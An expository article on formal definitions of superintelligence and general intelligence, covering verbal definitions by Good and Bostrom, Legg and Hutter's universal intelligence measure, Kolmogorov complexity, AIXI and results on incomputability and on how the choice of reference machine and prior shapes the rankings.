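# Formal definitions of superintelligence and metrics of general intelligence

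## The problem and the concepts needed to state it

Superintelligence is intelligence far above that of any human. General intelligence is the ability to do well at many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, whereas a chess program does well at only one. Both terms began as ordinary descriptions, and most people still use them that way. Mathematicians and computer scientists have also proposed defining them as quantities that one can prove theorems about or estimate with tests. These proposals differ greatly, but most try to fill the same few gaps in the verbal definitions, and many draw on a few ideas from reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn from reward) and the theory of computation.

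### Two verbal definitions

The older definition comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, whose paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. This argument requires the machine to surpass humans only at designing machines, not at every intellectual activity as the definition does.

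No machine could meet Good's definition if it is taken literally. A careful person never loses at tic-tac-toe, so no machine can far surpass that person at the game. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, fixed this by requiring a superintelligence to be either strongly superhuman or at least optimal, meaning that no better performance is possible, in every cognitive domain. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, adapted Good's wording to define a machine that is merely intelligent, and required parity with humans in "many, if not all" intellectual activities. Yudkowsky's definition still covers every domain, but anyone who drops that requirement, as Fox does, has to say which activities a machine may fail at.

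The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among them social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. His better-known definition, in *Superintelligence* (2014), requires an intellect whose "cognitive performance" is far above that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". The chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify, because it is smart only at chess. Under both definitions, the intellect could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it may or may not be conscious.

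Neither Good nor Bostrom lists the tasks. "Domains of interest" depends on whose interest counts and on how finely the domains are divided. A machine that cannot deal with people fails in one domain if social skill is a single domain, but in a dozen if skills such as negotiating, teaching and consoling count separately. It is equally unclear how to weight the domains, since a simple count gives crossword puzzles the same weight as scientific creativity. The AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter found the same gap when they surveyed proposed tests for machines in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007). Masum and colleagues had equated intelligence with doing well at a broad range of tasks, but acknowledged that they had not worked out which tasks, or how broad and important each one is. Legg and Hutter judged these to be among the most central problems in building any intelligence test.

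Definitions also differ in whom they compare the machine with. Good's "any man however clever" sets the standard at the best individual in each activity, and leaves out what people do in teams. In a 1998 paper, Bostrom used the best human brains as the standard. He denied that companies or the scientific community are superintelligences, because they are not intellects and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". By 2014 he allowed for a collective superintelligence, a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any present one across many very general domains. Recent usage is no more exact. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) ties artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the median human and artificial superintelligence (ASI) to superhuman ability in virtually all tasks, and treats intelligence as a continuum on which the two thresholds need no precise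 position.

The last gap in these definitions is that they don't specify resources such as time and money. Bostrom's book describes a copy of a human mind that runs ten thousand times faster than a brain and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. This mind would far outperform any human on a timed test, but would do only about as well as the person it copies on an untimed one. The term "cognitive performance" doesn't specify which test to use. Good guessed that a machine of ordinary human ability could become ultraintelligent for double the money, but left cost out of the definition.

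Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, argued that a definition of intelligence should not include limits on computation. If those limits are unavoidable, they reasoned, mentioning them adds nothing. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that no one would consider a rat with human-level learning and problem-solving more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. By contrast, the definitions they quote from Ray Kurzweil and Pei Wang make the use of limited resources part of intelligence.

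### Agents, environments and value

Legg and Hutter collected informal definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one, which equates intelligence with the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Although this is still in words, each of its nouns has a mathematical counterpart.

An agent is a system that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. The environment is the process that returns the next observation and reward after each action, and it includes the rule of the task. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. The agent's policy, written π, maps the history to the next action or to probabilities over the possible actions. The environment, written μ, maps the history, including the latest action, to probabilities over the next observation and reward. These definitions do not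 restrict how the agent or the environment works internally.

The reward is a number that conveys the goal to the agent. One can tell a person what a test requires, but not a dog, and perhaps not a machine, so the scheme rewards the right behaviour, as animal trainers do. Legg and Hutter point out that a low score may therefore mean that the agent could not do the task, or only that it took too long to find out what the task was.

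A small game adapted from one of theirs illustrates these parts. An agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide and has two actions, rest and climb. Resting gives 1/16 of a point. Climbing gives no points and puts the agent at the top. At the top, either action sends it down the slide and gives 1 point. The agent observes only its rewards. A policy of always resting yields 1/16 each turn, while a policy of always climbing yields 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on.

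Which is better depends on how much the agent's assessor cares about later rewards. The usual device is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the reward in turn *i* by γ to the power *i*. The value of a policy is then its expected discounted total, scaled so that a steady reward of 1 has value 1:

V = (1/Γ) × E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …], where Γ = γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Here E is the average over all possible chance outcomes. Always resting has value 1/16 whatever the discount γ. Always climbing has value γ/(1 + γ), which is 1/3 when γ is 1/2 and nearly 1/2 when γ is 0.95. If γ is below 1/15, always resting has the higher value, because a reward one turn away is then worth less than 1/15 of the same reward now.

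So the choice of discount factor can change the ranking. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten turns away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred turns away, so planning much beyond 20 turns makes little difference. Legg and Hutter wanted one definition rather than a different one for each γ. They considered weights of 1/*i*², under which the agent looks further ahead as it gets older, but settled on a simpler approach. They dropped the discount and admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Any preference for early reward is then part of the environment. Their own slide game halves all its rewards each turn, which is equivalent to playing the game above with γ fixed at 1/2.

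A high value in one environment is little evidence of intelligence, since "always climb" is a perfect policy for the slide and involves no learning whatever. Suppose the ladder is broken in a second game, so that climbing pays nothing and leads nowhere. Now add a third policy, which climbs once, rests once, and looks at what the rest paid. A payment of 1 means that the slide works, and the policy goes on climbing. A payment of 1/16 means that the ladder is broken, and it rests from then on. With γ at 1/2 the values are:

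| Policy | Working slide | Broken ladder | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rest | 1/16 | 1/16 | 0.063 |
| Always climb | 1/3 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Try, then decide | 1/3 | 1/32 | 0.182 |

The policy that learns scores highest, which is the result we want. But the plain average gives the two games equal weight. If broken ladders were much more common than working slides, never trying anything would score best.

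### Program length as a source of weights

With infinitely many environments, equal weights are impossible, so some environments have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter took their rule from Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, and an answer of 58 would be marked wrong, even though the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers followed by 58.

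Turning "simplest" into a number requires some theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by fixed rules. According to the Church-Turing thesis, which Fox sets out, such a machine can compute any function that a patient clerk could work out with pen and paper by following a procedure. The thesis is not a theorem, since "procedure" has no independent exact meaning, but every precise model of step-by-step computation so far has been no more powerful than a Turing machine. An environment is computable if a Turing machine can compute its probabilities. Its behaviour may still be random. For example, a very short program can give the odds for a fair coin even though no program can predict the flips.

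A universal machine is a Turing machine that can run the program of any other. Every general-purpose programming language does the same job. Fix one universal machine, U, as the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is then the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print it:

K(x) = the smallest length of any program p for which U(p) = x

Legg and Hutter's example of a simple string is a trillion 0s. A program that prints it needs a loop and the number one trillion, which fits in 40 bits, so a few hundred bits should be enough in an ordinary programming language. For a string that records a trillion coin tosses as 0s and 1s, the shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the string. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by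 more than ten bits.

Two properties of K matter for everything built on it. First, no program can compute K for every string. Running all the short programs to see which ones print *x* does not always work, because some run for ever and no general method can tell those from the slow ones. A search can keep lowering its estimate of K, but no general method can confirm that the estimate has reached the true value. Second, K depends on the reference machine, but only by a limited amount. Switching to another universal machine raises no string's complexity by more than the length of a translator that lets the new machine run the old programs. That length is negligible for a trillion-bit string but may matter for an environment whose whole program is ten bits long.

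Since a program can describe a computable environment as well as a string, environments have a Kolmogorov complexity K(μ) too. The universal prior gives environment μ the weight 2 to the power −K(μ), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. A 10-bit environment gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment gets 1/1,048,576, so the 10-bit environment counts as much as 1,024 environments of 20 bits. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is the sum of a policy's values across all computable environments, weighted in this way. AIXI is the uncomputable agent that scores highest on it.

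In the playground example, the broken ladder is presumably the shorter program, since it doesn't have to represent the top of the slide. If it takes 10 bits and the working slide takes 13, the weights are 8 to 1 in favour of the broken ladder. "Try, then decide" then averages 0.065, slightly ahead of "always rest" at 0.063. If the working slide's program is one bit longer, the weights become 16 to 1, the average for "try, then decide" drops to 0.049, and "always rest" scores higher. The lengths are invented, and the example uses only two games rather than all computable ones, but the arithmetic is the same.

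The prior depends on the length of an environment's description, which is different from how hard it is to do well in that environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a very complex environment that has no difficulty, because it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

### Three questions for every definition

One test of a definition of intelligence is whether it orders clear cases correctly. Failing this test can rule out a definition, but passing it does not prove the definition right. An agent that acts at random should rank below one that learns simple regularities, and a machine that can only play chess should rank below a modest learner that copes with many games. Legg and Hutter describe a case that is harder for conventional tests, a program assembled from separate routines for number series, shape patterns and verbal analogies. Such a program could earn a respectable IQ score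 and be nearly useless at anything else.

Legg and Hutter argue that a definition of intelligence need not also be a practical test, and they draw a comparison with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can verify that, so in practice they run many statistical checks. If they had defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could have built a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter acknowledge the opposing view that a definition should also be practical, which has some force for anyone who must decide whether an actual system has reached a threshold. Measurability also comes in degrees. A tester can compute some quantities exactly and can approximate others only by sampling or only from one side, while a few are useful only in proofs about idealised agents.

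A measure's results should depend as little as possible on arbitrary choices, which may include the discount factor, the reference machine, the list of tasks and the humans chosen for comparison. We can test this by changing one of them and seeing whether the ranking changes. IQ does well on measurability but badly on this criterion. The tests are cheap, and their scores are among the most stable in psychology, but an IQ is a position within a population, rescaled so that the average is 100. If machines were scored this way, their abilities might differ by orders of magnitude and the population would change with every new model, so the same system would get a different score each year without having changed.

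## Average reward over all computable tasks

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is a formula that specifies which tasks count and how much each one counts, which verbal definitions leave open. They began by gathering 70-odd informal definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), about half of them from psychologists and the rest from dictionaries, professional bodies and AI researchers. Three features kept recurring: intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to how well the agent succeeds at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Their working definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, combines these features.

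Some definitions fit this less easily. A statement signed by 52 experts describes intelligence through a list of abilities, such as reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. Legg and Hutter treat such abilities as causes and intelligence as their effect, so an agent could be intelligent through abilities that no human has. For them, creativity and consciousness likewise count only so far as they change performance. The psychologist H. Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity" was harder to fit. A child learns quickly but knows little, so whether it is as intelligent as an adult depends on how long one waits before scoring them. Legg and Hutter reasoned that instant success mostly reflects experience, while success in the very long run may need nothing better than blind trial and error. Their standard became learning as fast as the problem allows. The formula counts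 reward from the first turn, so slow learning lowers the score.

A survey can show how people use a word, but not that they use it correctly, and Legg and Hutter concede that it is hard to call any one definition objectively right. Their formula is:

Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ(π) (capital upsilon) is the universal intelligence of policy π. E is the class of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the value of policy π in μ. In the verbal definition, "ability to achieve" corresponds to V and "wide range of environments" to E, while the goals are defined by each environment's reward rule. Only the weight, 2^(−K(μ)), has no counterpart in the verbal definition.

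### What each part is for

Without a limit on reward, a single environment that gave a million points a turn could outweigh all the others. Limiting each turn's reward to 1 is not enough, because agents that earn 0.5 and 0.9 a turn forever both end up with infinite totals. Capping the total solves both problems and leaves any preference for early reward to the environment. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a turn with one that explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 a turn. The first has the higher total until turn 640, when the second overtakes it. A fixed discount would decide which agent ranks higher, but it would impose one time horizon on every task, and for any horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead, for example, is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

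Critics have objected that the real universe does not cap reward. Legg and Hutter reply that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, so strictly it belongs in a separate goal system between the agent and its environment. The cap would then be a property of the goal system, which they include in the environment only for convenience.

The second restriction is to computable environments. There are so many possible probability rules that most have no finite description. No computer could run a test in such an environment, and most would have little structure for an agent to learn. The restriction excludes no known physical process, since a Turing machine with enough time can simulate every law of standard physics, including quantum theory. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds the argument that a system of finite volume and energy can hold only a finite amount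 of information and can change state only finitely often in a given time. If someone discovered an incomputable process, Legg and Hutter would expect a new theory of computation to follow, and would rebuild the definition on that theory.

The choice of weights needs the most defence. Equal weights are impossible because their total over infinitely many tasks would be infinite, but infinitely many unequal weightings have a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose theirs because they think a test should, on average, reward the use of Occam's razor. In one of their examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". Anyone who says yes gets the note, and anyone who says no loses it. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will be saying yes every time. Unknown to the player, the man will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A player not intelligent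 enough to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive, but yes is still the intelligent choice. A measure that gave this game the same weight as the version without the gun would give little credit for seeing the pattern. The formula gives the game with the gun less weight because describing the exception takes a longer program.

Halving the weight for each extra bit corresponds to choosing programs at random. If a coin toss decides each bit until the program is complete, any particular program of *n* bits turns up with probability 2^(−n). Legg and Hutter use a reference machine on which no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, so these outcomes are mutually exclusive and their probabilities add up to at most 1. The weights therefore also add up to at most 1, and Υ always lies between 0 and 1.

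Legg and Hutter also use these uneven weights to answer Bruce Edmonds, who argued that the "No Free Lunch" theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Under this theorem, all search methods do equally well when averaged evenly over all possible problems, and Legg and Hutter reply that their average is not even. The reply is sound, but it means that the ranking of agents depends heavily on the weights. If one environment rewards only going up and its mirror image rewards only going down, every policy has the same average over the two unless one environment has more weight.

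### A specialist against a generalist

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 3 and 10 bits. A specialist scores 1 in the simplest and 0 in the others, while a generalist scores 0.6 in all three.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 10 bits | 0.001 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.5 | 0.376 |

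The specialist scores higher, although most people would call the generalist more intelligent. The 1-bit environment has about 80% of the total weight, so the generalist would need to score about 0.8 in every environment to match the specialist. An agent that was perfect in the 10-bit environment and failed everywhere else would score less than 0.001, far below the generalist. The formula therefore penalises specialisation only in complicated environments.

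Including the full class of environments helps the generalist. The three weights add up to 0.626, so the other environments can add at most 0.374. Each added environment raises the generalist's score and leaves the specialist's at 0.5, and the generalist takes the lead once the total weight passes 5/6. The total may never get that high, because the weights need not add up to 1. But a 1-bit environment is an extreme case, and in most programming languages no single task would have half of the weight. The generalist's score of 0.6 in every environment is also impossible in the infinite class, because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does.

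Even in the full class, though, simple tasks dominate the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) gives this as a reason to seek a different measure. It argues that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance on those of at most 100 bits almost completely determines the score. The 100-bit threshold depends on the reference machine, because long programs each have little weight but are very numerous. On any machine, however, the weights have a finite total, so some finite list of environments carries 99% of it and infinitely many others share the remaining 1%.

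The formula's heavy weighting of simple tasks is a more serious problem if ability at complex tasks doesn't come with ability at simple ones. An agent that plays chess well because it plans well in general will also collect reward in thousands of small games, which will raise its score. But two agents might differ mainly in how well they handle very complex problems, as a great scientist and a competent one might. Their scores could then be almost the same, and the agent that is better at complex problems could score lower because it is slightly slower to learn trivial games.

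### Ranking simple agents

Nobody can calculate Υ for an interesting agent, but Legg and Hutter argue that it ranks some simple agents correctly. An agent that acts at random ranks lowest of these because it exploits no pattern, though its score is not zero, since some environments give reward whatever the agent does.

A basic learner ranks above it. This learner keeps a table of the average reward that has followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. Many environments, simple and complex, have some pattern that this method can use. The basic learner also ranks above Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level. Deep Blue's value at chess is very high, but chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has a small weight, and in other environments Deep Blue misses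 even trivial patterns.

The basic learner also has limitations. One of Legg and Hutter's environments gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one. The best policy is to alternate, but the basic learner cannot represent this policy because its table ignores the previous action. An agent whose table covers the last two turns can represent it, but still maximises only the next reward, so in the playground game it rests instead of climbing, except when it climbs by chance. A third agent maximises the sum of the next two rewards and therefore climbs. Legg and Hutter rank the three agents in that order, from lowest Υ to highest.

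These arguments rest on what should usually happen rather than on calculation. In the alternating game the basic learner can do worse than chance, because it tends to repeat whichever action has the better record. A larger table also takes longer to fill, so the agent with the longer memory may earn less reward in an environment where one turn of memory is enough. The ranking holds only if the gains outweigh such losses in the weighted sum. This is plausible, but Legg and Hutter do not prove it, and they acknowledge that it is usually difficult to establish which of two more complex agents scores higher.

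Legg and Hutter also can't say where humans would rank. A person should do well in extremely simple environments. It is hard to know how they would do in more complex ones, since much of the brain is specialised for processing input from human senses, and Legg and Hutter allow that a person might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. So the measure gives sensible results in clear cases but no human score to compare machines with, which is the comparison that matters most for superintelligence.

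### How AIXI chooses an action

Legg and Hutter could be much more definite about the top of the scale, because Hutter had described the highest-scoring agent, AIXI, several years before they published the measure. To choose each action, AIXI predicts with a mixture of all environments, updates the mixture on what it has seen, and plans for the highest expected reward.

The mixture, written ξ (the Greek letter xi), is a weighted average of the predictions of every environment in the class. In the form that *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives:

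ξ(percepts, given actions) = the sum, over every environment ν, of w(ν) × ν(percepts, given actions)

A percept is an observation together with a reward, and w(ν) is the starting weight of environment ν. In AIXI, these weights come from the universal prior. The mixture itself behaves like an environment, since for any sequence of actions it gives the probabilities of the agent's percepts.

AIXI updates its weights by Bayes' rule. After each percept, it multiplies every environment's weight by the probability that environment gave to the percept, then rescales the weights. Suppose that a lever pays out half the time in one environment and three-quarters of the time in another, whose program is two bits longer. The odds start at 4 to 1 in favour of the simpler environment. Each payout multiplies those odds by 2/3, so after four payouts they are 0.79 to 1, and the more complex environment has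 the greater weight. An environment's weight drops to zero if it gave zero probability to a percept that occurred.

To plan, AIXI considers each action it could take now, each percept that might follow, each action it could take after that, and so on. It then works backwards through this tree, averaging over percepts with the mixture's probabilities and picking the best action at every choice. It takes the action with the highest resulting value. With two actions and two possible percepts per turn, planning ten turns ahead involves 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories. Every probability in the tree is a sum over infinitely many programs.

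A version of AIXI that considered only the two playground games could be worked out by hand. With the same program lengths as before, the odds start at 8 to 1 that the ladder is broken, and "try, then decide" is worth slightly more than "always rest", so the agent climbs. The climb gives no reward in either game, so the odds stay at 8 to 1. The agent then rests. A reward of 1 is impossible with a broken ladder, so if one arrives, the broken-ladder game's weight falls to zero and the agent climbs from then on.

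This procedure has no separate rule for exploration. *From AGI to ASI* explains that AIXI tries something uncertain when what it might learn is likely to bring enough reward later, and stops once it is sufficiently sure of its environment. It may also never explore. If the working slide's program were one bit longer, "always rest" would have the higher expected value. Resting reveals nothing about the ladder, so the agent would stay at the bottom of a working slide forever. This possibility matters for AIXI's long-run behavior.

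### Highest on average

No agent has a higher universal intelligence Υ than AIXI. A policy's value in a mixture of environments equals the weighted average of its values in each of them. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that in the mixture ξ, which is weighted by the universal prior, this average is the policy's universal intelligence. AIXI is by definition the policy with the highest value in ξ, so it also has the highest Υ.

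AIXI is therefore best on average but not in every environment. In the second playground example, AIXI earns 1/16 a turn on a working slide, where the crude policy of always climbing has a value of 1/3. AIXI comes out ahead only when the average also includes the environments in which climbing is a waste of time, using AIXI's initial weights. Those weights must match the measure's. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) specifies that AIXI has the maximum score if it shares the measure's reference machine.

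The two must also cover the same class of environments, which is complicated. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can identify which programs define proper probabilities and which eventually stop making predictions. AIXI's mixture therefore has to include programs that stop, so its probabilities can add up to less than 1, and someone has to decide how to interpret the missing probability.

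In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent has two actions, which give 1 and 2 points, and rewards lose half their value each turn. Whenever the agent takes the action worth 2, half of the remaining probability goes missing. If the missing half means that the game has ended, always taking the 2 is worth 2/3 and always taking the 1 is worth 1. If it is only a flaw in the program, and we rescale the remaining probability, always taking the 2 is worth 2. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. So even with one reference machine, which agent counts as most intelligent depends on a convention about how to treat missing probability.

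AIXI's top rank is also weak evidence that Υ measures intelligence. Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations, so AIXI was bound to come first. The case for Υ has to rest on the informal definition and how Υ ranks other agents.

The result also concerns AIXI as a learning algorithm, and should not be read as a claim about trained AI systems. AIXI starts with only its prior, so it would lose its first games of chess to Deep Blue and could not at first follow a question in English. Its score reflects all the reward it misses while learning. A trained language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text before it is tested. According to *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI should therefore be compared with a model's architecture and training algorithm together, scored over a whole lifetime of learning. A fair comparison with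 the trained model itself would require giving AIXI the same training data first. Even then, a specialised system might do better on a particular set of benchmarks, because AIXI's guarantee takes effect only as the set of tasks widens towards all computable ones.

### Why no computer can calculate the score or run the agent

Computing Υ requires K, which is incomputable, and also requires knowing which programs belong to E. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that there is no general way to tell whether a program will halt, and no practical way to know whether its rewards will stay within the cap. The paper calls the measure only asymptotically computable, meaning that a tester can keep improving an estimate, as with K, but can't confirm how close it is.

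Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI is incomputable whichever universal machine one chooses. They first assumed that some program computes AIXI's actions. One could then write an environment that runs this program as a subroutine and gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does exactly what AIXI would do. Once the agent does anything else, the environment gives a reward of 1 on every turn from then on.

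This environment is computable, so AIXI's prior gives it some weight *w* above zero. AIXI would earn nothing in it. Each zero reward matches what this environment would produce, so the environment's weight never falls below *w*. AIXI must therefore value breaking its pattern at *w* or more. But AIXI also learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, so its estimate of what it will earn by carrying on shrinks towards 0 and eventually drops below *w*. Breaking its pattern is then the best action, yet by assumption AIXI carries on. This contradicts the fact that AIXI always takes the best action, so the program cannot exist.

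The same trap works against any computable agent. Some computable environment gives that agent no reward but would have given almost any other agent a high reward. An agent with a long program loses little from this, because the trap has to contain a copy of the agent, which makes the trap's own program long and its weight in the average small.

Leike and Hutter also asked how incomputable AIXI is. Some incomputable quantities are limit computable: a program can keep revising its answer and will eventually settle on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has done so. They argue that a definition of a perfect agent should be limit computable if it is to guide practical research, and they show that AIXI as originally defined is not. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and establishing an exact tie is harder than finding the larger of two unequal numbers.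 The other is that the original definition counts only reward from histories that continue forever. A version that counts all reward, and only has to come within a small margin of the best value, is limit computable.

According to *From AGI to ASI*, some algorithms approximate AIXI and are guaranteed to improve with more computation, but the resources needed by the brute-force versions grow very rapidly with each equal step up in intelligence.

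## The choice of weights, and tests built by sampling

Universal intelligence gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and a program's length depends on the programming language. Legg and Veness give the example of a reference machine like Lisp, a language built around lists, on which environments that are easy to describe with lists have short programs and large weights. On a machine like Prolog, a language for stating logical rules, environments with a logical structure would have larger weights. Anyone trying to raise an agent's score would work on whichever kind of environment has more weight in the chosen language.

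The usual reply is that, by the invariance theorem, switching machines changes a complexity by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them. This is a good reply for prediction. Leike and Hutter explain that when a predictor uses the universal prior on a computable sequence of 0s and 1s, its number of errors is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. Switching machines adds only a constant to that limit, and a few dozen extra errors hardly matter over a long sequence.

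The reply fails for rankings of agents. A 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, and this factor never shrinks. In the playground example, a single bit was enough to reverse the order of two policies.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that one can build a reference machine that favours any chosen environment. Suppose that environment is chess. On the new machine, the one-digit program "1" produces chess. A program that starts with between one and ten 0s and then a 1 never halts. If a program starts with eleven 0s, the machine runs the rest as a program for the old machine. Chess now has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have less than 1/1,000. Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter ranked below a simple learner with a table of averages, ranks far above it on the new machine.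 The invariance theorem still holds, because any old program is only eleven bits longer on the new machine.

### A prior that enforces any policy

Hibbard's machine distorts the measure, and Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen machine can also distort AIXI itself. They start by shrinking all the weights in AIXI's mixture ξ by the same factor and giving the freed weight to one environment of their choice. The result is still a universal mixture, because every computable environment still has some weight.

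Let π be any computable policy, however foolish, and let ε be a small number. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent does what π would do. Once the agent does anything else, the reward drops to 0 and stays there. Leike and Hutter give ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, and call the result a dogmatic prior.

While the agent follows π, both parts of the mixture give the same probability to every percept, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative weights. After rescaling, these weights are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. Departing from π gives no reward in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The value of following π is its expected reward under ξ. AIXI follows π as long as this value is more than ε.

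In the playground, let π be "always rest" and ε be 0.05. Once AIXI has learned that resting yields a reward of 1/16, or 0.0625, it values resting at about that much and climbing at no more than 0.048. It therefore rests forever, even when the slide works and climbing is worth 1/3. It never gets evidence against the dogma, because it would have to climb to get it. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent earns 1 point for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. A dogmatic AIXI then also gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing by coin toss.

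This result rules out an invariance theorem for AIXI, and any claim that AIXI performs well on every reference machine. It also undermines Legg and Veness's expectation that very powerful agents such as AIXI would score highly on any machine if they could first practise on sample environments, because a dogmatic AIXI that chose its own actions during practice would still follow π. But the result does not contradict the theorem that AIXI has the highest score when its prior matches the measure's, and it does not show that any ordinary programming language produces a dogmatic prior. A dogmatic AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of its own policy accurately, but it never finds out what other policies would earn.

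Another of Leike and Hutter's priors makes AIXI indifferent between all policies if it cares only about its first *m* turns. The machine that defines this prior reads *m* random bits and uses them to scramble the agent's actions before the environment receives them, so no choice affects the odds of any reward. Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural because its shortest program is longer than *m* bits.

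### Which scores are possible

A dogmatic AIXI can imitate any computable policy as closely as one likes, so for any version of the measure, some AIXI with a different reference machine scores almost as low as any policy can. One can also keep AIXI fixed and make it score badly by giving nearly all the weight to an environment where its first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward. Leike and Hutter also proved that any computable policy, even "do nothing", comes within any chosen margin of the top score on some reference machine. A score of 0.9 is therefore not evidence of intelligence unless the choice of reference machine is restricted.

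Their theorem about computable policies in general doesn't require specially chosen weights. It states that for every policy, computable or not, some computable policy has almost the same score. In the proof, the computable policy uses a table of the original policy's first *k* turns and ignores what the original does after that. If the discount factor is 1/2, rewards after the tenth turn make up less than 1/1,000 of the total, so a table of AIXI's first ten turns comes within 0.001 of AIXI's score.

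Computable agents can therefore score arbitrarily close to the maximum, but none can reach it. The theorem doesn't show that near-perfect agents are practical to build. With a discount factor of 0.95, a table that achieves the same margin must cover 135 turns, and even with only two possible percepts per turn, it would have about 4 × 10⁴⁰ entries. No general procedure could fill it in, because AIXI is incomputable. The theorem also shows a limit of the measure, since a finished table would score almost the maximum without learning or planning.

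There may also be large gaps between the possible scores. If 99.9% of the weight belongs to an environment where the first action decides between full reward and none, every policy that makes a definite first choice scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Another argument for AIXI's optimality does not involve weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy is too, provided the class of environments includes all computable ones.

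They prove this by contradiction, assuming that some rival policy does at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then differ after some history that both could have produced. One can construct an environment that replays the percepts of that history. If the agent's next action is the one π would take, it gets a reward of 1 on every turn from then on, and otherwise it gets 0. The rival does worse than π in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

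The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs to store only a finite history and one action. The policies "always rest" and "try, then decide" disagree on the first turn. If an environment gives reward forever when the agent begins by resting, and never when it begins by climbing, then "try, then decide" does not dominate "always rest".

Policies still have different averages under any given set of weights, so the theorem does not make them all equally good. It shows only that Pareto optimality cannot distinguish between them in such a broad class of environments. Much smaller classes have the same problem, because the environments in the proof need only a finite number of internal states. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which may still serve as a gold standard once someone has chosen a reference machine.

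### Why equal weights are no escape

If the class had only finitely many environments, one could weight them all equally, which might seem to avoid the problem of choosing weights. Hibbard cites an estimate that the universe contains at most 10⁹⁰ bits of information, so a finite class need not be trivial.

With equal weights, however, the no-free-lunch theorem that Edmonds raised against universal intelligence applies again. Hibbard proved a version for agents in environments that are machines with a fixed, finite number of states, none of which can occur twice. If all machines of the same size have equal weight, every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards.

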